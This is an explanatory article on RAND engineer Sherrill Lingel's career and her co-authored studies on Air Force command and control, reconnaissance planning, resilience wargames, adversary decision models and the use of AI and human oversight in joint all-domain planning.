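# Sherrill Lingel: career and research on military command and control at RAND

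## Education, posts at RAND and main collaborators

Sherrill Lingel is a senior engineer at the RAND Corporation, an American non-profit research institute. Her published work concerns how the US Air Force gathers information, plans operations and directs its forces. By October 2023 she was running one of RAND's four research programmes for the Air Force. Nearly all her reports have several authors, and readers can seldom tell who did what.

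Command and control (C2) is the military term for the people, authority, procedures and systems a commander uses to plan, direct and adjust what forces do. Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) means collecting information with aircraft, satellites and other sensors and making it usable to a commander. The Air Force brings the two together in the Air Operations Center (AOC), a headquarters where a large staff plans, runs and assesses air operations. Some AOCs serve a region, such as Europe or the Pacific. In *Joint All-Domain Command and Control for Modern Warfare*, Lingel, Hagen and colleagues (2020) count six others that each serve a function worldwide: global strike, space, mobility, special operations, cyber operations and ISR.

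### RAND and Project AIR FORCE

RAND (2025) reports that it has about 2,000 people and yearly revenue of roughly $500 million. Lingel directed a programme in its Project AIR FORCE (PAF) division, which began as Project RAND and which RAND traces to the institute's beginnings in 1946. PAF is a federally funded research and development centre, which means that the government funds it over the long term while an outside organisation runs it. This arrangement is meant to give the Air Force analysis from people who know it well but are outside its chain of command. The Department of the Air Force has other such centres, but RAND says PAF is the only one concerned entirely with studies and analyses. RAND also runs two other defence centres. RAND's *Saving the Government Money* lists the Army as sponsor of the Arroyo Center, and the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Joint Staff, the Navy and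 others as sponsors of the National Defense Research Institute.

PAF divides its research among four programmes. Strategy and Doctrine covers geopolitical problems, Resource Management covers how to operate when money and supplies are short, and Workforce, Development and Health covers the department's people. Researchers in Lingel's programme, Force Modernization and Employment, study whether new technology and new ways of operating would help the Air Force meet future demands, and assess feasibility, performance, cost and risk. RAND's *Force Modernization and Employment Program* lists ISR and C2 among their specialities, alongside long-range strike, mobility, combat aircraft, space, cyber and nuclear matters.

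### Her posts

The main source for Lingel's career is one paragraph in *Achieving Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2023), RAND's announcement of an online panel that she moderated on 26 October 2023. RAND calls her "Dr." there but does not name her degree, university or field of study. It also lists two posts she held before the programme directorship, but does not date them or say which came first.

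For three years Lingel was a field analyst reporting directly to the leadership of Pacific Air Forces, the Air Force's command for the Indo-Pacific. The title suggests that she worked alongside the command's staff rather than from a RAND office, though RAND does not describe her duties. Pacific Air Forces covers half the globe and supports more than 46,000 airmen, most of them in Japan, South Korea, Hawaii, Alaska and Guam. Its commander also leads the air component of the joint US command for the region. In this post she would have seen up close the kind of headquarters that her reports examine.

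She also directed RAND's Technology and Applied Sciences department. RAND has a matrix structure: researchers belong to departments by discipline and work on projects run by divisions such as PAF, so a department director manages people more than projects. When RAND (2021) announced James Chow's promotion, it described his earlier job leading a research department as recruiting, hiring and developing technical research staff. RAND's *Research Department Director (RDD), Defense & Political Sciences (DPS)*, a 2024 advertisement for the head of a different department, describes the role in more detail. That director would manage about 200 researchers and 100 to 150 adjunct staff, hire 35 to 50 people a year from about 1,000 applications, take part in performance reviews, run a budget, and keep 35% of the working week for research. Lingel's department may have been larger or smaller. The advertisement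 lists four disciplinary departments, none of them called Technology and Applied Sciences. The closest name is Engineering and Applied Sciences, which has over 300 engineers and scientists according to XPRIZE's *Dr. Chris Pernin*, a biography of one of its directors. It may or may not be the successor to Lingel's department.

A programme director is responsible for the programme's research. RAND's 2025 advertisement for the head of Workforce, Development and Health listed the duties as building a portfolio of projects, maintaining relations with senior national security officials, recruiting and mentoring researchers, and making sure that the work was sound and on time. The director reports to the head of PAF and spends most of the time on management. The term is five years, with a possible extension of one or two. If Lingel's post is similar, she will probably be named on fewer reports while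 she holds it.

Chow held the Force Modernization and Employment post until 27 September 2021, when RAND made him head of PAF. Lingel must have taken it up within the next 25 months, but it is unclear whether she still held it in 2025 or 2026. If she directly succeeded Chow, a five-year term would have ended in autumn 2026, but someone else may have held the post between them, and RAND can extend terms.

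### Recent projects and the October 2023 panel

The same RAND paragraph lists four projects that were recent in 2023. One concerned air moving target indication (detecting aircraft in flight with sensors that pick out their movement) in the Pacific. Another dealt with joint all-domain command and control (JADC2) for "agile combat employment" in Europe. JADC2 is the US military's aim of planning, tasking and assessing operations in the air, on land, at sea, in space and in computer networks together. Agile combat employment is the Air Force's scheme for spreading aircraft over many smaller bases, so that an enemy cannot knock them out by striking a few large ones. Dispersal makes C2 harder, since a commander has to stay in touch with every base and tell each what to do. Lingel had earlier worked on the same European bases under electronic interference, such as an opponent's jamming of radios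 and radars. She had also led a team that independently assessed whether the Air Force's plan for ISR fitted the 2018 National Defense Strategy, the Pentagon document that put competition with China and Russia first.

RAND gives no report title for any of the four, which is hard to interpret because a study can be finished and in use without being public. RAND's page on PAF says the programme puts every cleared final report on the public website. Uncleared work stays on government networks, and many projects produce a draft that goes only to the Air Force sponsor.

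RAND closed the panel to outsiders too, admitting only people with military email addresses and no press. The panel was meant to take stock before the annual C2 summit that Air Combat Command, which organises, trains and equips the Air Force's combat air forces, was preparing for January 2024. The announced questions were where the department had made progress towards JADC2, how it could overcome the remaining technical, organisational and policy obstacles, and what allies could contribute. The speakers were General Kenneth Wilsbach, then commander of Pacific Air Forces, and three RAND researchers: Bonnie Triezenberg, Brien Alkire and Kristin Lynch. Lingel chaired the discussion, which is decent evidence of her standing with the Air Force but doesn't show her opinions, since a moderator mostly asks questions and the public could not listen.

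### How to read a RAND report

RAND's 2020 JADC2 report came from a project titled "AI Applications for JADC2". According to the report's preface, Air Combat Command's directorate of plans, programmes and requirements requested the work in 2019, and Lingel's future programme carried it out. PAF's rules required a general, or a civilian of equal rank, to sponsor each project. Major General Scott Pleus sponsored this one, and Lingel and colleagues thank him for guidance in shaping it. They also thank many AOC officers for helping to collect data. Formal peer reviewers and Air Force specialists read the draft.

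The client helped frame the project, which bears on how far to trust the result. This is normal for commissioned research, but it is a reason to look at which questions the team did not take up. RAND prints a notice that its publications do not necessarily reflect the opinions of its clients and sponsors. RAND also does not release to the public a companion volume, written with two additional authors, that contains the technical details, the assessment process and the scenario descriptions.

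A report's publication year can be later than the research it describes. Alkire, Kim and colleagues did the research for *Enhancing Assessments of Space Mission Assurance* (2020) between October 2017 and August 2018, about two years before publication. The JADC2 team likewise handed over its draft in September 2019.

This front matter does not show who wrote which chapter or had which idea, but the order of the names helps a little. Lingel is listed first on the JADC2 report, followed by six colleagues in alphabetical order and then David Blancett, out of sequence. The first name is often the project leader's. In two of the studies below, Lingel's name falls within an alphabetical run, so its position does not indicate Lingel's role.

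### Co-authors and shared studies

Chow is Lingel's earliest collaborator in this record. He holds a doctorate in mechanical engineering from Stanford, and his RAND staff page, *James S. Chow*, describes work on force planning and on detailed simulations of aircraft against air defences. In 2005 he was first author of *Protecting Commercial Aviation Against the Shoulder-Fired Missile Threat*. Lingel is seventh of the nine authors, who are listed alphabetically after Chow.

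The study was about whether to fit America's 6,800 airliners with defences against missiles that one person can carry and fire. Manufacturers had built more than 700,000 such missiles, many thousands were unaccounted for, and in November 2002 terrorists had fired on an Israeli airliner in Kenya and missed. The most promising defence was a laser jammer, which disrupts the missile's guidance so that it misses. The team estimated that installing the systems would cost $11 billion, that running costs would climb to $2.1 billion a year, and that developing, buying and operating them would cost about $40 billion in all (RAND, 2005). The federal government was then spending about $4.4 billion a year on all transport security, so running the jammers would have raised that by nearly half.

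The researchers accepted that one successful attack might kill hundreds of people and cost the economy more than $15 billion, in addition to a loss of public confidence that they could not put a figure on. They still advised against buying the jammers at once, mainly because the jammers cost far more than other homeland security measures. They were also concerned about reliability, since nobody yet knew how many false alarms the jammers would raise on civil aircraft or whether attackers could find a way round them. The team recommended more development work and, in the meantime, cheaper measures: keeping missiles out of terrorists' hands, guarding the ground around airports, and making airliners better able to survive a hit. Chow said the purchase might be appropriate if the country decided to spend far more on homeland security. RAND paid for this project out of its own discretionary funds,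 so it had no military client.

Brien Alkire, who spoke on the 2023 panel, shares more work with Lingel. He is an operations researcher with a doctorate in electrical engineering from the University of California, Los Angeles, and a background in optimisation, signal processing and communications. His RAND staff page lists three joint works with Lingel among his selected publications. Two of them, both from 2018, are a comparison of ways to command joint air operations in the Pacific and a wargame method for testing how well a command organisation withstands disruption. Lingel is second author of both, and Lawrence Hanser is also a co-author. RAND credits Alkire with developing a tabletop exercise for assessing C2 "risk and resilience", which appears to be the wargame method, although the 2018 publication has three authors.

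Their third joint work is the 2020 study of space mission assurance, which broadly means confidence that satellites and the systems around them will keep working when an enemy attacks them. Lingel is again listed seventh, this time of eleven authors, and again within a run of names in alphabetical order. The Air Force's director of space programmes wanted better ways to judge how resilient a set of satellites would be, because such judgements inform decisions about what to buy and how to plan operations. Alkire and colleagues conducted interviews, reviewed the literature and examined models. They identified five methods already in use and found that none dealt adequately with uncertainty.

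They described four shortfalls. Analysts had not agreed on baseline inputs and assumptions. They lacked methods for studying social and behavioural questions, such as what might deter an opponent from attacking satellites. Few assessments showed how losing a satellite would affect the fighting on Earth, and few covered more than one kind of space mission. The team thought assessments of other kinds of warfare had the same weaknesses, but that the problems were worse for space because it was newer as a place to fight, many organisations shared responsibility for it, and secrecy rules kept analysts from seeing one another's data.

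At a minimum, the team recommended that analysts vary their assumptions and see how much the answer changes. For harder cases it favoured robust decision-making, which looks for choices that work well across many possible futures instead of the best choice for one predicted future. To connect space operations with the fighting on Earth, it proposed starting from the result a campaign needs. One example, with invented figures, sets a goal of destroying six bombers within the first 12 hours and compares how many weapons the attacker would need under two satellite designs. A commander can use that answer more readily than a count of surviving satellites. The team did not assess the case for a separate Space Force, which was outside its scope, but said such a service might reduce the fragmentation or, by splitting space from air missions, make it worse.

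David Blancett, the eighth author of the JADC2 report, also worked on the space study. Matthew Sargent is the fifth author of the JADC2 report. RAND prints only authors' names at the front of these reports, so they don't show either man's field. Alkire is not an author of the JADC2 report, but Lingel and colleagues thank him among the RAND staff who helped. Other help of this kind may not appear in a list of co-authors.

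## Research on reconnaissance and on command organisations under pressure

Commanders ask for more reconnaissance than the available aircraft and satellites can supply, so someone has to choose what each sensor observes. Lingel is the first author of a 2008 RAND report on that choice. Its first recommendation is essentially a framework that three RAND colleagues published a year earlier.

### Deciding what reconnaissance aircraft look at

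Some targets appear for only a few minutes. *New Tools Can Make Intelligence Collection More Responsive to Time-Sensitive Targets* (Rhodes, Hagen and Westergren, 2007) gave the example of a terrorist who comes briefly into the open. To spot such a person, the Air Force needs either a sensor already in the right place or an officer who can quickly reassign one. Under the process the paper described, a collection manager gathered requests from the air, land and maritime commanders and other users, then ranked them in a single list. The list showed the order of the tasks, but not how much more important one was than the next or which of the commander's aims each served. This made it hard to judge quickly whether a new target was worth giving up an old one.

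Rhodes and colleagues proposed three additions. The first, called strategies-to-tasks, is a written chain from broad aims down to particular jobs. In their example, the chain runs from protecting US forces, to monitoring the enemy's weapons of mass destruction, to observing suspected storage sites. Planners then match sensors to the job, such as radar that detects moving vehicles to follow traffic around a site, or optical and infrared sensors to spot the movement of chemical weapons. The second addition is a utility, a number for the relative importance of each objective and task. The third is an estimate of the chance that a collection will succeed, since cloud or camouflage may prevent it. Planners can multiply the utility by this chance to get an expected utility, and assign aircraft by that figure instead of by importance alone.

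An example with invented numbers shows how this could change a decision. Suppose planners divide 100 points of utility between two goals, giving 60 to protecting US forces and 40 to keeping supply routes open. Within the first goal, watching a suspected chemical weapons site gets 30 points and finding missile launchers gets 20. Within the second, watching a bridge gets 15. One aircraft is due to photograph the site and then watch the bridge. Someone then reports a launcher.

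| Task | Objective it serves | Utility | Chance of success | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph the site (planned) | Protect US forces | 30 | 0.4 | 12 |
| Watch the bridge (planned) | Keep supply routes open | 15 | 0.8 | 12 |
| Find the launcher (unplanned) | Protect US forces | 20 | 0.7 | 14 |

Cloud over the site cuts the chance of a useful picture there to 0.4, so the site's expected value is 12 (0.4 × 30). The launcher's is 14, which makes it the better choice. An officer with only a ranked list would leave the aircraft over the site, because the site is worth 30 and the launcher 20. If the launcher is so far away that the aircraft would also miss the bridge, the diversion gains 14 and loses 24, and the officer should refuse it.

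The 30 and the 20 are invented values. In a real headquarters, experienced staff would supply them, but they would still be judgements, and small changes can reverse the decision. With a utility of 17 instead of 20, the launcher's expected utility falls to 11.9 and the aircraft stays where it is. Using decimals can also make these guesses look like measurements. Each component may also argue for high values for its own requests, much as it would for a high place on a list.

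Rhodes and colleagues defend the numbers by comparing them with the ranked list. Someone had to judge importance to produce that list too, and it didn't give the officer on duty a structured way to see how much more one task mattered than another. In their fuller report, *A Strategies-to-Tasks Framework for Planning and Executing Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance*, they argue that linking targets to the commander's guidance would let officers quickly compare an unplanned collection with those already scheduled. This argument seems right but limited. Although writing the values down doesn't make them correct, it lets a commander see and dispute them before the aircraft take off.

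Lingel and colleagues' 2008 report, *Methodology for Improving the Planning, Execution, and Assessment* of ISR operations, makes this framework part of a larger cycle. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making Better Use of ISR*, the team recommended the framework for daily planning and added two further methods. The first was a suite of computer models that let planners test a collection plan in simulated combat, with short-lived targets appearing as the fighting went on. The second was an assessment process, covering the whole operation, to judge how well the ISR systems had met the commander's objectives as well as their tactical performance.

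RAND published one simulation of this kind, the Collection Operations Model, at about the same time. It is agent-based, meaning that each simulated player follows its own rules and the overall result comes from their interaction (RAND, 2009). It is also stochastic, meaning that chance affects each run, so the analyst looks at the spread of results over many runs. RAND intended it for questions such as what mix of forces to use and where to base them. RAND's list of publications by the researcher Lance Menthe includes both the model and the 2008 report, so the model may have been part of the recommended suite.

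Assessment could also answer the objection about invented values. If staff record which collections helped the commander, they can correct the next month's numbers. The Air Force does not seem to have done this. A later RAND study, which began by examining the value of Predator and Reaper drones in the Middle East and nearby regions, found that the service still lacked a consistent, quantitative, evidence-based method for valuing what its airborne ISR provides. The researchers refocused the project on developing one.

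Lingel returned to the subject from the analysts' side in Menthe, Goldfeld and colleagues' *Technology Innovation and the Future of Air Force Intelligence Analysis* (2021), on which she is fourth of eleven authors. The Air Force's intelligence staff wanted to know how new tools could help the Distributed Common Ground System, the network whose analysts interpret sensor data. The first volume describes growing amounts of data, shrinking deadlines, and tools and databases that make it hard for analysts to find what they need. Because analysts had to work through everything the sensors collected, they had little time for larger questions. The simple arithmetic above omits this limit because it treats only the aircraft's time as scarce. The second volume connects the larger questions with the future threats in the 2018 National Defense Strategy and examines technologies that might free analysts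 from routine work.

### Testing whether a command organisation would hold up

In 2015 and 2016 a RAND team worked for Pacific Air Forces on how to compare different ways of organising C2 for joint air operations. Wargames were the usual tool. Players normally form opposing teams and plan a series of moves, and umpires decide what happens. Because the organisation is fixed in advance, players get practice in working within it but don't find out whether a different one would have coped better.

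*A Wargame Method for Assessing Risk and Resilience of Military Command-and-Control Organizations* (Alkire, Lingel and Hanser, 2018) sets out an alternative based on assumption-based planning, which RAND developed for the Army in the 1990s to find the weak points in a strategic plan. The wargame method applies this approach to the organisation itself, treating it as the plan. The report defines command-and-control risk as the likelihood of adverse conditions together with their effect on the operation, and resilience as the organisation's built-in ability to resist, adapt to and recover from such conditions.

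The players are 12 to 24 specialists, ideally from all the services and civilian bodies that would take part in the operation, with experience in areas such as logistics and intelligence. The game has no opposing teams, moves or disruptions. A facilitator describes the whole operation in the past tense, as something that has already succeeded, staying as neutral as possible about who was in command. The players then work backwards and ask what must have been true of command and control for each part of the operation to succeed. The past tense may also make players less inclined to argue with the scenario.

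One of the guide's example assumptions is that the air commander could communicate reliably with forces far forward. A recorder types it into a spreadsheet that everyone can see. At this stage the facilitator discourages debate about how serious or likely a failure would be, and aims for a list of ten to 30 assumptions. The group then asks whether the failure of each assumption would harm the operation, however improbable that failure is. Losing touch with forward forces plainly would, because the commander could no longer give them tasks. For the assumptions that remain, the group asks whether failure is plausible under each organisation. It might be plausible where the commander is far from the forces and an enemy can jam or hack the link, and less so where the commander is close by. The facilitator looks for consensus and, if there is none, takes a vote.

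An assumption that passes both tests counts as a risk, and usually fewer than a dozen do. For each one, the players name a signpost, an early sign that the assumption is starting to fail, such as an enemy probing the communications network. They also propose "shaping" actions to help prevent the failure, such as having a cyber team protect the network, and "hedging" actions to limit the damage afterwards, such as sending up aircraft that can relay messages.

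Finally, the players rank the risks. They use an online tool to compare two risks at a time, choosing which is more important in the scenario. The tool combines their choices into one ranking, using a statistical method based on the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's 1927 "law of comparative judgment". The number of pairs grows quickly (14 risks make 91 pairs), so the tool divides them among the players and guarantees only that at least one person judges each pair. With 12 players, that is about eight pairs each, so one person's opinion may decide a comparison in what the guide calls a consensus ranking.

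The guide's sample scenario is a fictional magnitude 9.0 earthquake in the Philippines, after which US forces fly in 25 million pounds of relief supplies in a little over a month. The guide compares two ways of organising command. In one, the regional commander for the Pacific runs the operation directly. In the other, that commander sets up a joint task force with its own commander.

In the sample results, each organisation has ten risks, four of them common to both. Under the regional commander, the most important unshared risk was that air operations might not respond to the needs of the disaster area. The suggested remedy was for the air headquarters to run a separate tasking cycle for the relief effort, which is the routine that produces orders for aircraft. For the task force, the top risk was that its commander might lack the legal and command authority to act in time, and the remedy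 was a checklist of the authorities needed. The most important shared risk was that portable communications equipment might not be available.

Alkire and colleagues print these figures only as a sample, and a count of ten risks for each organisation would not show which was better in any case, because it gives a fatal weakness the same weight as a nuisance. The details are more useful because they show planners specific gaps to work on. For two of the four shared risks, the players had a fallback but no way to prevent the failure, and for another they could suggest only prevention.

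The method's main limit is that it cannot measure how much the command organisation contributed to success, because every game begins from a success. Alkire and colleagues say this could lead to faulty conclusions when C2 is the main driver of performance, which is presumably when a commander most wants an answer. They also warn that the method treats the organisation as fixed, although real ones change during an operation, and they suggest scripting such changes into later versions or letting players make them. The choice of players can also skew the results. A group of Air Force officers may identify mainly the risks that concern the Air Force, so the guide tells facilitators to call on quieter participants and watch for bias towards one service. RAND reports that several federally funded research centres now use the method, which suggests they find it practical, but nobody has yet shown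 that the risks such games identify are the ones that appear in real operations.

### Making an adversary's decisions harder

The wargame method is used to find ways one's own headquarters might fail. The two volumes of *Leveraging Complexity in Great-Power Competition and Warfare* (Lingel, Sargent and three colleagues, 2021) examine how the United States might overload an opponent's. The first volume starts from the idea that the United States should keep complexity low for itself and make it as high as possible for its adversary. Multidomain operations, the kind that JADC2 is meant to coordinate, are supposed to help. An opposing commander who faces an air raid, a network failure and an unexpected ship movement within the same hour has to work out whether they are connected and which to deal with first.

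The team approached this with what it calls a complex adaptive systems lens. A complex adaptive system has many interacting parts that change their behaviour in response to one another, as a military staff and its enemy do. A jet engine isn't such a system, despite its thousands of parts, because a turbine blade doesn't adapt when a fuel pump fails. RAND presents the first volume as an initial look at how the lens might show where the United States could use complexity to its advantage. The second contains a review of research on such systems, a user manual for the lens and a mathematical model of the adversary's decision process.

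The lens is useful mainly for avoiding the mistake of assuming that an opponent under attack will carry on as before, only more slowly. Suppose an attacker jams the radios that connect a headquarters with its field commanders. The headquarters might slow down, or it might let junior officers decide for themselves and end up faster than before. Anyone who wants to impose complexity has to consider both possibilities.

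The mathematical model is a Markov chain, a process that moves between states. The probability of each move depends only on the present state, not on earlier ones. In a decision process, the states might be stages such as noticing an event, understanding it and choosing a response.

Suppose, using invented probabilities, that a headquarters must complete those three stages in order and has a 0.5 chance of completing its current stage in each time step. For a stage with chance *p* of completion per step, the expected time *T* satisfies *T* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*T*, because one step always passes and the staff then have a 1 − *p* chance of still being in the same stage. Solving this gives *T* = 1/*p*, so each stage takes 2 steps on average and all three take 6. If conflicting reports reduce the chance of completing the second stage to 0.25, that stage takes 4 steps on average and the whole decision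 takes 8.

The average understates the effect when there is a deadline. The headquarters has about a 66% chance of deciding within six steps in the first case and about 43% in the second. The formula also suggests applying pressure at the slowest stage. Halving the chance of completing a stage doubles the time it takes, so the same proportional disruption causes the longest delay there. Lowering that chance from 0.5 to 0.25 adds 2 steps, and lowering it from 0.25 to 0.125 adds 4.

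A chain this simple fits awkwardly with the idea of a complex adaptive system, whose parts by definition change how they behave. Its probabilities stay the same however long the staff have struggled, and it no longer describes the jammed headquarters that delegates its decisions. Delay is also only a proxy for the attacker's aim. An opponent who skips the stage of understanding will decide quickly, and may do something more dangerous than a slow and careful opponent would.

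The larger difficulty is that nobody knows the real probabilities. Lingel and colleagues acknowledge in their first volume that little is known about how to impose complexity for the greatest operational effect, and that spending on science and technology was not aimed at quantifying it. An officer cannot yet predict that a given combination of attacks would lower a stage's probability from 0.5 to 0.25, or check afterwards whether it did. Until that changes, the model can help analysts think clearly about where delay comes from, but commanders cannot use it to choose an operation.

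Kilambi, Sargent and colleagues later worked on the measurement problem in a RAND follow-up from the same research programme, *Developing Models and Metrics to Assess the Impacts of Complexity*. Sargent is the only author it shares with the 2021 volumes. The follow-up assesses mathematical ways to quantify complexity in wartime and to find the parts of a process most vulnerable to it. In April 2022, ASDNews (2022) reported that the Air Force Research Laboratory had given BAE Systems, a defence company, a three-year contract worth $2.8 million for a similar purpose. The company was to model an adversary's reasoning and estimate how different attacks would affect the adversary's ability to respond, with the aim of driving it to indecision. The contract shows that the Air Force was interested in the idea, but the announcement did not mention RAND's work, so it is not evidence that Lingel's team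 prompted that interest.

Andreas, Dorismond and Gamarra, two of whom work at the Air Force Research Laboratory, used a chain of the same general kind in *Adversary Decision-making using Markov Models*. In their first experiment, they used an absorbing chain, which stops once it reaches certain states, and varied the states and actions to see how an outsider could influence the adversary's later decisions. In the second, they used a Markov decision process, in which the adversary chooses actions to gain rewards but does not know at first what those rewards are. This allows for an opponent who learns, unlike the three-stage example with its fixed probabilities.

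## Artificial intelligence in military planning: the 2020 report and the 2021 paper

In 2019 Air Combat Command asked Lingel's team where artificial intelligence, or plain automation, could help staff plan multidomain operations, in which different kinds of forces act together. In an attack on a missile battery, for example, a satellite might find the battery's radar, a cyber unit might feed it false targets, and an Army rocket launcher might destroy it. Lingel and colleagues wrote that the forces for such an attack already existed, but they doubted that anyone could combine them in time, because a modern battery can fire and start moving away within five to 30 minutes. JADC2 is the Pentagon's attempt to make combining them fast enough.

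### How the Air Force planned in 2019

The AOC's air-tasking cycle lasts about 72 hours. Strategy staff set the objectives, planners choose targets, aircraft and weapons, and operations staff run the day's flying. While crews fly one day's orders, the staff prepare orders for the next two days. Meetings take up much of the time, and commanders and lawyers review the plans at several levels. Flying units receive the plan more than ten hours ahead so they can work out their own tactics.

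This care reduces the risk to aircrew and civilians, and the team thought the cycle worked well for steady operations such as a strategic bombing campaign. A war with China or Russia would probably start with the United States on the defensive, and a 72-hour cycle is of little use if the enemy can reach its goal in 60 hours. Even in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, 79% of the aim points were on targets that staff had planned outside the cycle, though most air operations center (AOC) staff worked on targets chosen in advance.

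The software slowed the work. An air operations center had more than 40 applications spread over three to ten networks, and the two most widely installed, a chat program and ordinary office software, did not connect to the rest. If staff combined secret coordinates with top-secret material, the result stayed on the top-secret network, and people on the operations floor had to copy the coordinates back by hand. During one Pacific exercise, planners spent two hours before each commander's briefing preparing slides. When the shared drive filled up, staff deleted old files, including records an algorithm might have learned from.

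### The study and its three scenarios

The team reviewed earlier research and technical documents, visited AOCs, interviewed operators and held its own workshops. It first looked for places to add AI to existing work and found opportunities throughout. But this approach tied the study to the processes that were causing the trouble, so the team also considered what command and control three operations, drawing on ideas from recent wargames, would need in about ten years. It drew a flowchart for each operation, without assuming that an AOC building would still exist, and suggested types of AI for the steps that seemed suitable.

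In one scenario, the attack on air defences, software would recommend a plan and then find forces to carry it out. The team mentions a proposed "marketplace" in which units offer their sensors and weapons at a price that reflects the jobs they would have to give up. This resembles the calculation for diverting a reconnaissance aircraft in Lingel's earlier work and has the same difficulty, since somebody has to set the prices.

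Another scenario uses hundreds of small, cheap drones to watch about 10,000 square kilometres, with the Taiwan Strait as the example. The drones would fly and operate their sensors autonomously, and an attack would follow only from a detection based on combined data from several drones. The third scenario is disaster relief.

The team produced designs but did not build the software, and it calls its scenarios simplified versions of very complex operations. Because the companion volume is not public, outsiders cannot check how the team decided that a step was ready for automation.

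### Disaster relief, step by step

The relief scenario is an evacuation of civilians from a foreign country after a nuclear accident. The team modelled it on the US relief effort in Japan after the 2011 earthquake, tsunami and Fukushima accident, in which US forces evacuated more than 7,000 military families. The steps in the flowchart are to identify the evacuees and a course of action, match people with transport and supplies, and then follow the operation as it happens.

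Across the three scenarios, Lingel and colleagues list ten planning tasks that software could help with, seven of which apply to the evacuation. They also list 31 kinds of data, of which the evacuation needs 28. Nine of those 28 are needed only for the evacuation, including diplomatic clearances, information on medical services and forecasts of where radioactive material will drift.

In the flowchart, people still make some decisions. The public volume lists tasks and data separately, so the pairings below are illustrative. The last column gives a decision that a person would probably keep.

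| Task for software | Data it would need | Decision for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Build a shared picture of the area | Maps, weather, reports from the host government and aid groups | What to show foreign partners |
| Plan evacuees' routes | Forecast of radioactive drift, medical services, State Department information | Who leaves first |
| Find and choose aircraft and supplies | Aircraft readiness, crew skills, stocks of protective equipment, priorities | Whether to take aircraft from another job |
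| Clear the airspace | Flight plans, diplomatic clearances, airspace orders | What to do if a clearance is late |
| Write orders and messages | Chosen aircraft, special instructions | Whether to send an unusual order |
| Check progress | Mission reports, performance measures | Whether to change the plan |

Suppose the wind shifts and radioactive material starts drifting towards an airfield where 400 people are waiting. Within minutes, software could pick another airfield, work out bus routes, find two aircraft that were due to carry drinking water, check the airspace and draft the orders. An officer would still have to decide whether moving the 400 people matters more than delivering the water. If the host government's road reports were a day old, the software might send the buses to a closed bridge, and faster planning would not prevent that mistake.

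Much of this information belongs to foreign governments, aid groups and other US departments, so the Air Force cannot fix it with its own data rules. In 2011 the responders shared information through a Pentagon website that had several problems. The team recommended giving the website more computing power and adding filters to show people different versions of the same picture depending on their clearance.

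### Does the argument for automation hold?

The argument starts from the claim that combined operations need faster planning. The 60-hour example supports this for a war in which the enemy moves first. The Iraq figure is more ambiguous because it also shows that the old headquarters could handle many unplanned targets, at least against a weaker opponent. The team replies that unplanned sorties are riskier and less efficient, and that the AOC had neither the people nor the tools to direct them on a large scale. Some preparations cannot be hurried. Cyber units may need weeks or years to get into an enemy's network, so a plan made in minutes can use only the access they already have.

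Lingel and colleagues list four obstacles to speed that better software would not remove: commanders often lack authority over cyber and space forces, the different forces plan to different timetables, regional headquarters are organised differently, and communications may fail. If permission to use a cyber tool takes two weeks, software that selects the tool in two minutes saves almost no time. The team therefore calls automation of the cycle probably necessary but not sufficient. Letting junior commanders decide more for themselves could also save time, though it would make their actions harder to coordinate. Useful automation need not involve AI; a fairly simple program could have made the slides in the Pacific exercise.

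The team argues that automation depends on a command structure, usable data and suitable algorithms, and that the Air Force should develop all three together. The report gives two supporting examples. Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, had built a popular tool for planning tanker flights, but it did not save the data that passed through it. Planning software from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had stalled because Kessel Run would have had to rewrite it for its own platform.

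When everything is developed together, a delay in one part can hold up the others. The command structure also cannot be fully settled while ideas about how to fight keep changing. The team proposed working in rounds of trying an idea in a wargame, seeing what is missing, building some of it and trying again. It wanted the Air Force Warfighting Integration Center to lead on new concepts and, with Air Combat Command, to compare command structures. The Chief Data Office would set rules for saving and labelling data, and a single organisation would oversee the scattered software projects.

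This seems a sensible way to proceed, but the team admits that it depends on steady leadership for longer than most senior officers stay in a post. A half-finished system could be worse than the old one if staff came to rely on automated coordination that failed when an enemy cut the network. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, an American defence think tank, raises a related worry in *Big Centralization, Small Bets, and the Warfighting Implications of Middling Progress*, whose title lists its three concerns about JADC2.

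Data is probably the weakest part. The team advised the Air Force to save everything, because storage is cheap and nobody can predict which records will be useful. But it also acknowledged that real data on the air-defence scenario was lacking and that simulated data might not apply. Saving every file from peacetime and counterinsurgency operations would not provide data on a war with China.

### People "on the loop"

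Lingel and colleagues recommend processes in which machines pass information to one another while decision-makers stay "on the loop", which they define as a human overseeing the process and able to interrupt it when necessary. Someone "in the loop" has to approve each action before it happens, whereas a process with an officer on the loop carries on even if that officer is distracted.

The difference matters most when there is a lot to check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software issues 120 orders an hour and a person needs two minutes to check each one. One officer could check only 30 an hour, so requiring approval for each order would slow the system to that rate. With the officer on the loop, all 120 would go out, and 90 would go unchecked unless something drew the officer's attention to them.

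The report is less consistent on this than its summary suggests. In a later passage on personnel, it proposes limiting AI to recommendations for now, with a person in the loop, and gradually handing over more tasks as researchers get better at explaining what algorithms do. The two positions are compatible if having a person on the loop is the later goal. But the public volume does not specify what error rate software must achieve before the handover or who would approve the handover.

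The team's discussion of errors covers corrupted data, opaque neural networks and the need for staff to trust software neither too much nor too little. It also argues that the small drones suit techniques that work fairly well most of the time, because losing some drones is acceptable. That reasoning does not cover a wrongly identified target. The team does not say in the public volume who would be responsible for a mistaken attack, how long a person would need to stop one, or where current legal reviews would fit in a process that takes minutes. These are serious omissions in a plan for automating parts of an attack, even if the companion volume deals with some of them.

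A system's explanations are a doubtful test of when to hand over control, because it can produce a convincing reason for a wrong answer. *AI for Military Decision Making*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that language models can produce made-up justifications and false information that sounds confident. A record of how often the system was right in conditions like those of the operation would be better evidence.

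### Lingel's 2021 paper and the Walsh study

Lingel gave her own view in a paper for the 2021 Dubai International Air Chiefs' Conference. General Brown of the US Air Force spoke about JADC2 and its use of AI at the air force leaders' conference in Dubai that November, according to The National's *Data and coding the new weapons in digital age of warfare* (2021).

Lingel's message was more cautious. RAND's *Developing a Concept of Operations for Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2021) argues that the military must first do the "grunt work" of building an information foundation by labelling data, storing and moving it securely, and making it easy to find. Commanders need this information anyway, and the algorithms would use the same data. Lingel expected little progress without this foundation.

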